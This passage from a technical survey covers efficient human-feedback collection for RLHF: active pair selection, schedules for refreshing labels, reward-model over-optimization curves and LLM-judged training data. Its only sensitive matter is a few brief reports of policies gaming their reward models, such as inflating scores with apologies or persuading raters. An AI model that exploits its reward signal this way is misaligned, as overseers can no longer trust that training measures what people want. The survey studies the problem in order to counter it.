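3. The pair with the highest variance in predicted choice goes to the rater.
4. After 64 labels, the reward model and the policy both update, and the next batch begins.

A hundred full reward models would take a lot of compute, so the versions share one large network. Each version adds two small networks on top of it, one trained on the labels and one that keeps its random starting values. The random networks make the versions' predictions differ until training on the labels brings them into agreement. All the added networks together increase the parameter count by well under 5%.

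Asghari and colleagues compared four ways of collecting and using labels:

| Algorithm | Whose answers the rater compares | When training happens | How the pair is chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The original policy's | Once, after all the labels are in | At random |
| Periodic | Those of the most recently retrained policy | Every 25,600 labels, starting over each time | At random |
| Online | The current policy's | After every 64 labels | At random from 16 answers |
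| Information-directed exploration | The current policy's | After every 64 labels | Highest variance among 16 answers |

Earlier online methods had tended to improve for a while and then collapse. To prevent this, the two online algorithms here use the training signal

p − ½ + ε

where p is the predicted probability that an answer beats its partner, and ε is a small positive number. Without ε, training pushes the better answer up exactly as hard as it pushes the worse one down. With it, the balance tips slightly toward making both more likely.

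Information-directed exploration used fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training on 200,000. This measured tenfold reduction in labels combines the effects of selection, judging the current policy's answers, updating often and adding ε. Comparing the method with online training best isolates the effect of selection. Asghari and colleagues credit both online training and selection with large gains, but they give no separate multiplier for selection.

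The paper also gives a much larger figure, a 1,000-fold saving at a million labels. Nobody measured this. The researchers fitted a formula to each algorithm's results and extended the curves:

win rate = 1 − 0.5 (n / a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of labels, a and b are constants, and the win rate is how often the rater would prefer the trained policy's answer to the original's. The projection extrapolates offline training to a billion labels, 5,000 times as many as the experiment had prompts. The multiplier is how many times more labels offline training needs to match the new algorithm. For it to grow from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the new algorithm as for offline training. If the true ratio were 2, the multiplier at that point would be 500. The formula also assumes that both win rates keep climbing toward 100%. If offline training levels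 off below that, no number of labels would let it catch up, and the multiplier would mean little.

The main limit on the measured result is that no people took part. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, simulated the rater. It had been trained on real human feedback. For each pair, it scored both answers, converted the scores to a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, and used that probability to pick one at random. The noise in its choices therefore had exactly the form that the learner assumed. It also had a single set of preferences, unlike a pool of human raters. The same simulator computed the win rates, so they would also rise if the policy learned to exploit the simulator's flaws.

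Asghari and colleagues argue that the simulator's choices are more complex than the behavior of the smaller models learning from it, so the findings are more likely to carry over to people. This reasonably answers the concern that the task was too easy, but it doesn't address disagreement between raters. The experiment shows that a model can learn a predictable rater with far fewer labels, but not how much of that saving would remain with human raters.

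Some of the benefit may come from avoiding comparisons between answers that mean the same thing. For a prompt asking whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." A random draw will sometimes produce pairs like the first, and a filter for near-duplicates would remove many of them without an ensemble. The method never skips a prompt, even one where every answer is predictable. Asghari and colleagues leave choosing prompts to future work.

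### Informative for the reward model, or useful for the policy

The best pairs of answers for training a reward model may not be the best for training a policy. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested this using answers to each prompt from 30 open-weight language models. An ensemble estimated each answer's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate, a selection rule picked two answers, and an LLM judge scored them. The resulting pairs were used to train a reward model and, separately, a policy through direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from the pairs without a reward model.

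| Selection rule | Policy's mean gain on four benchmarks | Reward model's gain on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain pair (InfoMax) | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Largest plausible quality gap (DeltaUCB) | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| One answer that looks good and one that looks bad, with some randomness (DRTS) | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Always a large model against a small one, with no judge (DeltaQwen) | 0.137 | 0.100 |

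Selecting the most uncertain pair produced a worse policy than selecting at random. For the reward model, its advantage over random selection was 0.019, just under the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues treat as meaningful. Rules designed to select pairs with a wide gap in quality between the two outputs did much better on both tests. With 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs, the policy outperformed one trained on 60,000 random pairs, which is the basis for the paper's claim of similar or better results with one-sixth of the annotations. The reduction was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match the full dataset.

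The labels on wide-gap pairs are often the easiest to predict. DeltaQwen is the extreme case. It pairs an answer from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and assumes that the larger model wins. It produced the best policy in the table without any judgments. The policy learned from the clear contrast between good and bad answers, which is present even when the outcome of the comparison is predictable. However, much of the advantage came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, and the method did considerably worse with two alternatives to DPO.

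Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, recommend nearly the opposite. They want a reward model that orders every pair correctly, and they argue that near-ties deserve the most attention. Suppose the estimated reward gap is between 1 and 5 for one pair and between −0.5 and 0.5 for another. The first estimate is less precise, but the order of that pair is already clear. A label on the second pair could still show which answer people prefer. Zhao and Jun therefore compare the uncertainty about each gap with its size. They report that their methods need fewer labels than existing methods on both real and synthetic preference data.

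Both recommendations can be right, because DPO benefits from clear examples and a reward model has to learn where the boundary lies. However, finding out which answer most raters prefer takes about 100 labels when they split 60–40 and about 10,000 when they are nearly tied at 51–49. At 51–49 the choice hardly matters, since the less popular answer disappoints only 2% more of the raters.

Selection may also add little if the policy already produces a good mix of answers. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested a two-stage rule in online DPO that first chose prompts on which the policy was uncertain, then filtered pairs by the predicted gap in reward. The rule did not consistently outperform random selection with the same number of labels. The next section describes another experiment in which selection did not help.

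### Asking about what earlier teaching missed

A program can also choose questions based on where its earlier training data were weak. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may steer the cup away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to a person. A reward model fitted to those demonstrations can be confident but wrong about distance from people. Ordinary active learning then uses its first questions to correct the mistake.

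*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from a method that sorts the features of a task into well taught, poorly taught and irrelevant. The robot keeps what the demonstrations taught it about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the poorly taught ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have almost no weight. It then chooses the comparisons with the highest information gain. Most of these concern the poorly taught features, because that is where its remaining uncertainty is.

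In simulation, the robot's behavior scored 13.0% higher than with ordinary active learning after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten, averaged over 20 configurations. The largest difference was 30.8%, after four questions in one configuration. The researchers also tested a version that aimed questions at the poorly taught features without first discarding the mistaken beliefs, and it learned more slowly than the full method.

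Twelve people then answered ten questions for each of two coffee-carrying tasks under each of four conditions. Discarding the mistaken beliefs improved the robot's learned reward. So did telling people which feature to attend to, and doing both helped more than the sum of their separate effects. People also found the questions easier with an explanation. However, the researchers gave the robot the correct list of poorly taught features, so the study did not test whether it could find them itself. All four conditions used information gain to choose questions, so the study doesn't show that questions chosen this way beat random ones with human raters.

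In simulation, when only one feature was poorly taught, performance with explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined. The answers concerned only that feature, so they gave no information about how to weigh it against everything else. One participant was also unsure how much priority to give the named feature.

### When disagreement marks a matter of taste

When raters split on a pair because their tastes differ, a selection rule should stop choosing that pair once the split is known. In principle, a rule based on disagreement between reward models can do this. *RewardUQ* (2026) sets out the usual assumption that each answer has a fixed reward and all the randomness lies in the rater's choice. Under that assumption, differences between reward models should reflect only model uncertainty.

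In practice, reward models learn from noisy labels, and the noise affects how much the models disagree. Suppose a program has 20 labels on each of two kinds of answer pair, and raters split 50–50 on one kind and 95–5 on the other. If the reward models differ only through sampling error, the variance of their predictions will be p(1 − p)/20, where p is the share of raters who pick one of the answers. The variance is 0.0125 for the evenly split kind and 0.0024 for the other. But the expected information gain is roughly the variance divided by 1.39 p(1 − p), which is 0.036 bits for both.

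A rule that selects by variance will therefore favor the evenly split kind until that kind has about 105 labels, when the two variances are equal. The program could have learned more in total by using half of the extra 85 labels on the other kind. Dividing the variance by p(1 − p) removes this bias but makes the rule more sensitive to errors in predictions close to 0% or 100%.

A prediction near 50% is a more useful signal when the question has a correct answer. Uncertainty about a step of mathematics usually means that the model has something to learn, but a prediction near 50% about which joke is funnier may be right because raters may be evenly split. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) studied models that judge individual steps of a solution. It combined the uncertainty of a single prediction with disagreement across an ensemble and found that the two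 complement each other.

### When a confident model never asks

Selecting outputs by disagreement also misses errors that every version of the reward model shares, as in the earlier example of two candidates that both wrongly predict 99%. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly a model's confidence can mislead training when nothing outside the model corrects it. In the experiments, each language model wrote eight solutions to every mathematics problem and was trained as if the most common answer were correct.

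Performance improved at first and then collapsed. Before the collapse, the majority answer was correct less and less often, because each round of training made the model more likely to repeat its mistakes. Training stayed stable when the researchers left out problems on which the majority was wrong.

They then supplied the correct answers to 20% of the problems and compared ways of choosing which ones. One rule selected the problems with the highest entropy, meaning those on which the eight answers were most scattered. These are the average scores, in percent, on six mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of model:

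| Correct answers supplied for | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No problems | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| A random 20% | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| The 20% with the highest entropy | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| 20% chosen by the researchers' method, CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All problems | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Selecting by entropy beat random selection for only one of the three models, and neither did much better than supplying no answers. This may be because entropy favors problems with scattered votes, while a large majority for a wrong answer does more damage. If the votes of eight solutions split 3–2–2–1, the entropy is 1.91 bits. If seven solutions share a wrong answer and the eighth is right, it is 0.54 bits, so the rule supplies the correct answer to the scattered case first. Without the correct answer, training in the second case rewards the seven wrong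 solutions and penalizes the right one, the reverse of what it would do with the correct answer.

Wang and colleagues measure the damage as the distance between the training signals that the majority answer produces and those that the correct answer would produce. This distance is 5.7 in the lopsided case. In the scattered case, it is 4.8 if the majority is wrong and one of the answers with two votes is right. CARE tries to predict the distance before asking for the correct answer, using small classifiers trained on the correct answers it has already obtained. The classifiers use the model's internal activations, solution lengths and vote patterns. CARE also keeps the majority answers that look most reliable and drops the rest from training.

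CARE's advantage probably comes partly from training only on the problems with correct answers supplied, since random and entropy selection also did better when the researchers trained them that way. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against relying on a model's confidence than for CARE's selection method.

It also differs from a feedback program because the labels were correct answers rather than people's preferences, and entropy measured how scattered one model's answers were rather than how much several reward models disagreed. If all eight solutions agree on a wrong answer, the entropy rule gives the problem its lowest priority. A label would not help in this setup anyway, because training only compares the eight solutions with one another and has nothing to reinforce if all are wrong. But a reward model learns the most from a label that contradicts a confident prediction,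 so never asking people about those predictions does more harm.

### Mixing targeted and random queries

Random selection gives people some pairs that the model is confident about, in proportion to how often the policy produces them. Targeted selection would skip these pairs, but it improves the model faster where its estimated uncertainty is high. A feedback program needs both, though there is little evidence on the right proportions.

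Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated comparisons between 100 items with hidden values. Their best rule paired items whose outcome seemed closest to 50–50. It used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, and random pairs needed more than 17,500 to outperform it. They also tested mixtures of random pairs followed by targeted ones, and an even split worked best on average. With about 550 comparisons, however, this mixture did worse than random pairs alone. The mixture and the random baseline also used different methods to calculate ratings, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of mixing.

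An even split is still a practical way to begin, because it lets a program test whether targeting works on its own raters:

1. Choose half of the pairs at random from the current policy's answers. Choose the other half by disagreement between reward models, after removing near-duplicate answers. Record how each pair was chosen.
2. Set aside a third of the random labels for testing. Measure accuracy and calibration on these alone, because targeted pairs are unusually hard and would make the model look worse than it is.
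3. Train one reward model on the remaining random labels and another on an equal number of targeted ones. Compare them on the test labels, and compare the policies that they produce if there is enough computing power.
4. If the targeted labels do better, give them a larger share of the next round. If they don't, go back to choosing at random.
5. Where the reward models keep disagreeing after many labels, ask ten or more people about a few of the pairs. If people are evenly split, stop selecting pairs of that kind.
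6. Keep choosing some pairs at random in every round, and read the ones on which a rater contradicted a confident prediction.

Suppose that a program collects labels on 500 randomly chosen pairs, and the reward model is 99% sure of the outcome on 200 of them. If that confidence were accurate for all 200, about two labels would contradict the model. But suppose that ten of the 200 involve a kind of question on which raters choose the predicted answer only 70% of the time. Then about five labels would contradict it. Five could still occur by chance, and a much rarer error would probably not show up, a problem discussed in a later section. But reading five pairs takes only a few minutes, and if three of them involve the same kind of question, the next round can include more questions of that kind.

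## When to collect fresh judgments during training

A reward model can predict its raters almost as well as any model could and still become unreliable a few hundred training steps later. Its accuracy applies to the kinds of outputs that raters have judged, and training moves the policy toward outputs that they haven't. Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, an early essay on the cost of human judgments, explains that people can label a set of images once and train many models on it, but feedback on answers is specific to the system that wrote them. Because a system in training keeps writing different answers, developers have to decide how often to replace their labels.

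### How training leaves the labels behind

Suppose that one in every thousand of the original policy's answers is of a kind that raters dislike but the reward model scores above everything else. Only about 0.2% of random pairs contain such an answer, so the mistake barely affects measured accuracy. But if the policy writes 1,000 answers to each prompt and we keep the one with the highest predicted reward, we will keep a bad answer about 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, because it makes answers that the reward model overrates more common.

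*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports that a reward model had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy kept exploiting this for inflated rewards until training collapsed.

Some errors in a reward model do less harm than others. If the predicted reward is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, then selecting answers by predicted reward yields half the predicted improvement, so quality still rises. Quality falls when the reward model has learned a pattern that holds only among the answers raters saw. If longer answers were always better in the labeled data, the reward model may score longer answers higher without limit, and the policy will keep adding length after it has stopped helping. More labels on answers of ordinary length would do little to correct this, but a few on very long answers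 could.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) corrects for the shift without new labels by retraining the reward model on the old comparisons, weighted to reflect what the current policy is likely to write. This produced a more accurate reward model and a better final policy. But reweighting can only reuse existing judgments, so if raters have never compared 2,000-word answers, it can't show what people think of them.

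### The over-optimization curve

The best-known measurements of this decline come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The researchers needed more labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they replaced the raters with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. Its scores defined the "true" reward, and it labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, then optimized policies against the smaller models and tracked both the smaller models' scores and the "true" reward.

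The true reward rose, peaked and then fell while the predicted reward kept climbing. For reinforcement learning, this formula fits the true reward:

R(d) = d ( α − β log d )

Here R is the gain in true reward, and d, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original, measures how far the policy has moved. The constant α sets how fast R rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. Larger reward models had a smaller β.

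The curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.8 when d is 4.5 and falls to zero when d is 12.2. For best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, the formula is d(α − βd). Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so a safe limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other.

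*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The experiment used GPT-4's choices as the true reward, so it too measured a model's approval rather than people's.

Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as many labels helped substantially, but training four times on the same labels made no difference. They also found that a KL penalty worked like early stopping. It slowed the policy's movement away from its starting point but did not raise the true reward at any given distance from that point, though they suspected this result was sensitive to their training settings.

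Collecting more labels in advance may not allow much more optimization. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* finds that the KL budget, which sets how far a policy should move, should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many labels would justify only 2.3 more units of KL divergence. However, the proof assumes that nobody uses information about the rewards to choose which pairs to label, so it doesn't cover collecting judgments on the policy's new answers after it has improved.

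Gao and colleagues estimated what such a program could gain. If training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a newly trained reward model for each stage, and α and β stay the same throughout, the final reward increases by

β d log k

In the example above, splitting the distance of 4.5 into two stages raises the gain from 1.8 to 3.0. If each of k stages runs to its own peak, the total gain is k times 1.8. The gain can't keep growing this way indefinitely, and Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail when stages become very short. They did not test repeated collection. Their true reward also left out any difference between what raters choose and what people want, including differences that arise when policies learn to persuade raters. A later section covers such policies.

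### Weekly collection at Anthropic and Meta

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's team collected new comparisons and retrained its models roughly every week. Crowdworkers compared answers from the latest policies, and the team trained new reward models and policies on the old and new comparisons together. Training makes a policy's answers less varied, so the team deployed several versions at once to keep the comparisons diverse.

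The team also tested whether fresh labels helped for reasons other than quantity. They trained two policies, each with a reward model trained on about 44,000 comparisons. One dataset contained only comparisons of answers from early models. The other took a third of its comparisons from early models, a third from models whose answers an early reward model had filtered, and a third from policies in the weekly cycle. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture. This is good evidence for fresh labels because people compared the policies and the datasets were the same size.

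The final reward model was right on 74% of held-out comparisons from the early models, 70% of those from the filtered ones and 67% of those from the weekly policies. Accuracy can fall like this even if the reward model hasn't become worse, because as a policy improves, both answers tend to be good and people may disagree more about which is better. Having two raters judge some of the new pairs would show whether disagreement has increased.

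Fresh labels may not help if raters are answering the wrong question. To find weaknesses in its models, Anthropic asked crowdworkers on the harmlessness task to pick the more harmful of two answers. Their labels showed what to avoid but included few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. Policies from an earlier stage of the project gave the same exaggerated replies to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. More labels of the same kind would have had the same gap. The team partly fixed the problem by training on more helpfulness prompts, and it planned to ask people for the best answer instead.

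*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, describes a similar weekly routine. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons and trained five successive RLHF versions. It gathered new preferences using the latest model before each round of tuning, because reward model accuracy can drop quickly on a new model's answers. Raters compared the new model's answers with the previous model's, so Meta used the same labels to train the reward model and to test whether the chat model had improved.

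Meta also scored its policies with a second reward model, trained on public datasets, and saw no sign that the two models' scores were diverging. It suspected that the repeated updates had helped, but it had no run without them for comparison. One early version became worse at rhyming after training only on answers from the version before it, and adding the best answers from all earlier versions fixed this. Teams that refresh their labels therefore have reason to keep old data too.

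### A cycle of training, stopping and asking

Weekly collection is practical when a comparison takes seconds. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied tasks on which good judgments would be expensive. They used a reward model for most of the scoring and returned to the expert for new judgments when the model became unreliable.

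The experiments used two tasks. In one, Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters, wrote 1,000-word short stories. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for AI alignment research and planned the best first experiment. The "expert" was a stronger language model, Claude Opus 4.1 for stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for plans. It critiqued each output in detail, then scored it from 0 to 100. The proxy, the cheap reward model, started as a copy of the model in training.

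Training directly on the expert's scores, with on the order of 100,000 judgments, raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. Ye and Benton treat these gains as the most that training could achieve and report every other method's result as a percentage of them.

The first was to change its instructions:

1. The current policy writes new outputs, and the expert judges a sample.
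2. A strong language model reads ten expert critiques next to the proxy's own and writes a rubric, a set of grading instructions for the proxy. The researchers generate 10 or 20 rubrics and keep the three whose scores best match the expert's on 800 to 960 other outputs.
3. The policy trains for 50 steps on the proxy's scores under those rubrics.
4. The expert judges 100 of the policy's new outputs. If the average score has not fallen significantly, training continues. If it has, the cycle returns to step 1.

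The second way was to fine-tune the proxy on thousands of the expert's critiques and scores, then fine-tune it again on fresh ones at fixed intervals.

| How the proxy learned | Stories, share of the possible gain | Plans, share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| No expert guidance, stopped before quality fell | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgments | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
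| Fine-tuning, fewest judgments | About 80%, with 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning, most judgments | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

Rubrics helped with stories mostly in the first round. After that, revised rubrics raised the expert's score only a little, and for plans they did no better than the original instructions. Showing the proxy a few complete examples of the expert's grading helped little unless each story prompt had its own examples. Most of the expert judgments in the rubric experiments were used to choose between rubrics and check for over-optimization, so the number of judgments needed for checking matters when labels are scarce.

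Fine-tuning also requires a minimum amount of data. Fine-tuning the story proxy on a small number of expert judgments made it agree less with the expert than it had before. Agreement recovered and then improved with more data, and Ye and Benton recommend a first batch of thousands of judgments.

They also tried two rules for choosing which outputs the expert should judge. One picked the outputs on which ten scores from the proxy varied most, and the other picked those on which the proxy and the expert disagreed most. Neither rule produced a proxy that matched the expert better than one built from randomly selected outputs, either at the start of training or after the policy had changed. Two rubrics written from the same outputs differed more than the selection rules did on average. The result applies to prompts built from five or ten outputs, chosen from about 100. It does not show whether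 selection would help when a proxy learns from thousands.

A further experiment shows why the reward model needs judgments from later in training. Ye and Benton used each of the story proxies from successive rounds to train the original policy from scratch. All of the proxies matched the expert about equally well on the original policy's stories, so a test at the start of training would not have distinguished them. After several hundred steps, the later proxies matched the expert better than the first did, and two of them recovered the full gain. The first proxy, which had learned only from the original policy's stories, did not recover it. The later proxies had also learned from more judgments in total, which may explain some of their advantage, but Anthropic's comparison of equal-sized datasets suggests that fresh judgments also help.

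### Why written feedback can carry more than a score

Ye and Benton also trained a proxy to predict the expert's scores without the critiques, using as many judgments as their largest fine-tuning schedule. Each update restored its agreement with the expert, but within 200 training steps the policy was over-optimizing again. The proxy trained on full critiques was much more robust. A proxy trained on the critiques without the scores did as well as one trained on both.

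A single score conveys little information. Repeated scores by Opus 4.1 for the same story varied by 4 to 5 points. If the quality of stories varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, a score carries about 1.3 bits about a story's quality, assuming normal distributions. It also doesn't show why the story is good or bad. If a story gets 40 because its ending contradicts its opening, a reward model that sees only the number might attribute the low score to the length, the subject or the style. A critique that names the contradiction rules those out, so the reward model is less likely to learn a pattern like the one about apologies. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) argues more generally that reducing feedback to a number discards information and often leaves a signal that nobody can interpret.

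However, the proxy trained on critiques also wrote out its reasoning before giving a score, while the other produced a number directly. The reasoning itself may have made it harder to exploit. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) helps separate the effect of training on human critiques from the effect of written reasoning, because all of its reward models wrote critiques. Some earned reward only for predicting the preferred answer, while others also earned reward for making the same core arguments as a human critic. After about 70 training steps, the second group did consistently better on the validation set of HelpSteer3, a preference dataset. This suggests that the content of human critiques helps, though the test measured performance on existing answers, not robustness while a policy trains.

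Writing a critique takes longer than choosing an answer, so a program may not have the budget to collect one for every comparison. *EnGRICH* (2026) proposes collecting critiques for a small fraction of comparisons and only a choice for the rest. Its reward model learns from the critiques which points a good evaluation should cover, then uses those points when training on the other comparisons.

### Deciding when to stop and how many labels to buy

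Two measurements can guide the schedule, the first being whether the policy is still improving in the expert's judgment. Ye and Benton used 100 judgments for each check. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points across outputs, the average of 100 has a standard error of 1 point, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 1.4. A fall of three points would therefore be unlikely to happen by chance. Ye and Benton counted a fall of one standard deviation as significant. If they meant the standard deviation of the difference between two averages, an unchanged policy would fail about one check in six by chance, so a second sample is worth taking before acting.

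Checks based on simple comparisons need more labels. With 100 comparisons between the current policy and an earlier one, the standard error of the win rate is 5 percentage points, so a current policy that wins 45% of the time would be hard to distinguish from an equally good one. Telling them apart with reasonable confidence would take about 400 comparisons.

The second measurement is how closely the proxy matches the expert on the current policy's outputs. For each prompt, this is the correlation between the proxy's and the expert's scores on several outputs, and the correlations are then averaged across prompts. Ye and Benton needed about 1,000 judgments to measure this cleanly. If the true correlation is 0.4, a sample of 100 gives a margin of error of about ±0.16, even before allowing for similarities between outputs to the same prompt. That is too imprecise to choose between rubrics whose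 correlations differ by 0.1.

A good correlation between the proxy and the expert's score doesn't replace the 100-judgment check. In some later rounds, the expert's score fell although the correlation was still positive. Ye and Benton found that estimates of progress that assumed small, smooth changes were too optimistic. Quality could collapse suddenly when outputs became incoherent or very long, and an average correlation can hide such a collapse.

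Their fine-tuning schedules are a starting point for a budget. To calculate the totals here, we assumed three updates, which is consistent with the savings they report for stories.

| Schedule | First batch | Training steps between updates | Each update | Total judgments | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, heavy | 20,000 | 800 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 100% |
| Stories, light | 9,000 | 500 | 4,500 | 22,500 | About 80% |
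| Stories, ultra-light | 3,000 | 500 | 1,500 | 7,500 | About 80% |
| Plans, heavy | 6,000 | 250 | 3,000 | 15,000 | 100% |
| Plans, light | 3,000 | 250 | 1,500 | 7,500 | 100% |

Each update is half the size of the first batch. The light schedule for stories used three times as many judgments as the ultra-light one without a clear benefit, though unstable training hurt the results of both. The policy wrote 64 stories per training step, or 32,000 in 500 steps, and the expert judged about 5% as many under the ultra-light schedule.

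A program with an expensive expert could proceed as follows:

1. Collect about 3,000 critiques and scores on the current policy's outputs, and train the proxy on them. Spend another 1,000 judgments on measuring its correlation with the expert, using prompts that are not in the training data. If the proxy does no better than it did before training, collect more before starting on the policy.
2. Save a copy of the policy every 50 to 100 steps. Track output length, repeated phrases and unexpected changes of language, which cost no labels. As a further check, train two reward models on separate halves of the labels and optimize against only one. Anthropic's team found that the two scores agreed early in training and then separated. They may still share mistakes, so agreement does not prove that the policy is safe to keep optimizing.
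3. Ask the expert to judge 100 outputs every 100 steps, and sooner if one of the free signals changes. Use the same prompts each time. Over 500 steps this takes 500 judgments, a third of the size of an ultra-light update.
4. If the expert's score falls, judge another 100. If the fall is real, go back to the last good copy of the policy, because Ye and Benton found over-optimization hard to reverse.
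5. Collect about 1,500 fresh judgments. Include outputs from both the good copy and the later, worse policy, because the later outputs contain the mistakes that the proxy failed to penalize. Add the new judgments to the old ones, retrain the proxy and resume.
6. Refresh at least every 500 steps even if no check has failed, since the proxy can lose accuracy before quality visibly falls.
7. Stop when an update no longer leads to a higher score from the expert. At that point, more labels of the same kind are unlikely to be worth their cost.

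The right interval depends on the task. Haiku 4.5 over-optimized more suddenly than Qwen3-8B, which is a reason to check more often at first. Asghari and colleagues note that more frequent updates tend to help, but training new models each time takes more compute.

### What remains unknown with human experts

Ye and Benton used a language model in place of a human expert to judge all the stories and plans in their experiments. They ran each method only once or twice, on two tasks, so the savings are rough estimates even for that kind of expert. With people, time alone could rule out some of the schedules. Nurse practitioners in Jeong and colleagues' study took 18 minutes per judgment. At that rate, a check of 100 outputs would take 30 hours, the ultra-light schedule 2,250 hours, and the heavy schedule 15,000 hours.

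People's judgments also vary more than those of a single model following a fixed prompt. Several experts may disagree about what makes a good research plan, and one expert's standards may drift over months of reading improving work. A fall in the average score could mean that the raters have become stricter. Mixing outputs from an early version of the policy into each check, without telling the experts which they are, would show whether this has happened. If scores for the old outputs fall by the same amount, the policy has probably not become worse. Asking experts to compare old and new outputs directly avoids most of this problem but requires the larger samples described above.

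Human critiques may also not be as useful as those of Opus, which wrote at length about every output. People may write only a sentence or two, and their stated reasons may not be what drove their judgment. Some people in Wu's choice-blindness experiment, for example, justified answers they had originally rejected. A proxy trained on such explanations could learn reasons that played no part in the choice. To test this directly, researchers could have human experts judge the same outputs with and without critiques, train a proxy on each set, and count the training steps before fresh human judgments show quality falling.

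## Letting predicted judgments stand in for human ones

A feedback program can use predicted labels to train a model or to estimate how people would rate a system, for example what share of its answers they would approve. Labels that work well for one of these uses may not work well for the other.

Suppose an LLM judge gives the wrong verdict on a random 10% of comparisons. Its labels may do little harm as training data, since reversing 10% of the HH-RLHF labels lowered the accuracy of Wu's smaller reward model by less than one point. But if people prefer a system's answer 90% of the time, the win rate based on this judge's verdicts will be 82%. Now suppose another judge approves eight percentage points more answers than people do. We can measure the excess with a modest human sample and subtract it from the judge's approval rate. But the subtraction doesn't show which approvals were mistaken,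 so a model trained on the judge's approvals would still learn from the mistakes.

### Predicted labels as training data

The largest published example of the first use comes from researchers at the company Skywork AI. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million pairs of answers from more than 40 public sources. Language models had written nearly all of the material, and many of the labels were unreliable. The team used a small amount of human work to decide which labels to keep, in two stages. The first stage covered about a million pairs and ran for eight rounds:

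1. Language models describe each pair: the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, and what a good answer should contain.
2. People check some of the pairs and record the better answer. They must use a search engine for factual claims and have code run before judging it. They may consult language models but have to make the final decision themselves.
3. A reward model trains on pairs that LLM judges have labeled, and the researchers test it on the human-checked pairs.
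4. For each human-checked pair, the software retrieves similar unchecked ones. If the reward model got the pair wrong, it retrieves eight. If the reward model gave the right answer a probability p, it retrieves 8(1 − p), rounded up, so a correct prediction at 70% brings in three new pairs and one at 99% brings in one.
5. Several LLM judges label the retrieved pairs by majority vote. Their prompt includes similar pairs with the labels that people gave.

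The second stage was automatic. The team kept a pair if the reward model gave its existing label a probability above 50%. Otherwise, the decision came from the LLM judges, again with human-labeled examples in the prompt. The team also trained a separate reward model only on human-checked pairs and used it as a further filter. In the end, they kept 26 million pairs.

The best reward model trained on those pairs has 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model, which is almost nine times as large, averaged 73.8. The improvement did not come from quantity alone, since adding 12 million unfiltered pairs in an earlier version of the dataset did not improve on the team's starting model.

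Liu and colleagues measured the human contribution in the first round. Filtering by LLM judges alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Showing the LLM judges similar human-labeled pairs as examples added 0.9 points compared with using the judges without them.

How annotators worked affected the score even more than whether humans were involved. Their labels raised the score by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers. The gain rose to 1.1 points when they also had the descriptions from step 1, and to 3.2 when they could also use search engines and other tools. The model could probably predict much of what an unaided reader would say, but a reader who looks things up adds information that neither of them had. Some of that information came from other language models, so these labels are not purely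 human evidence.

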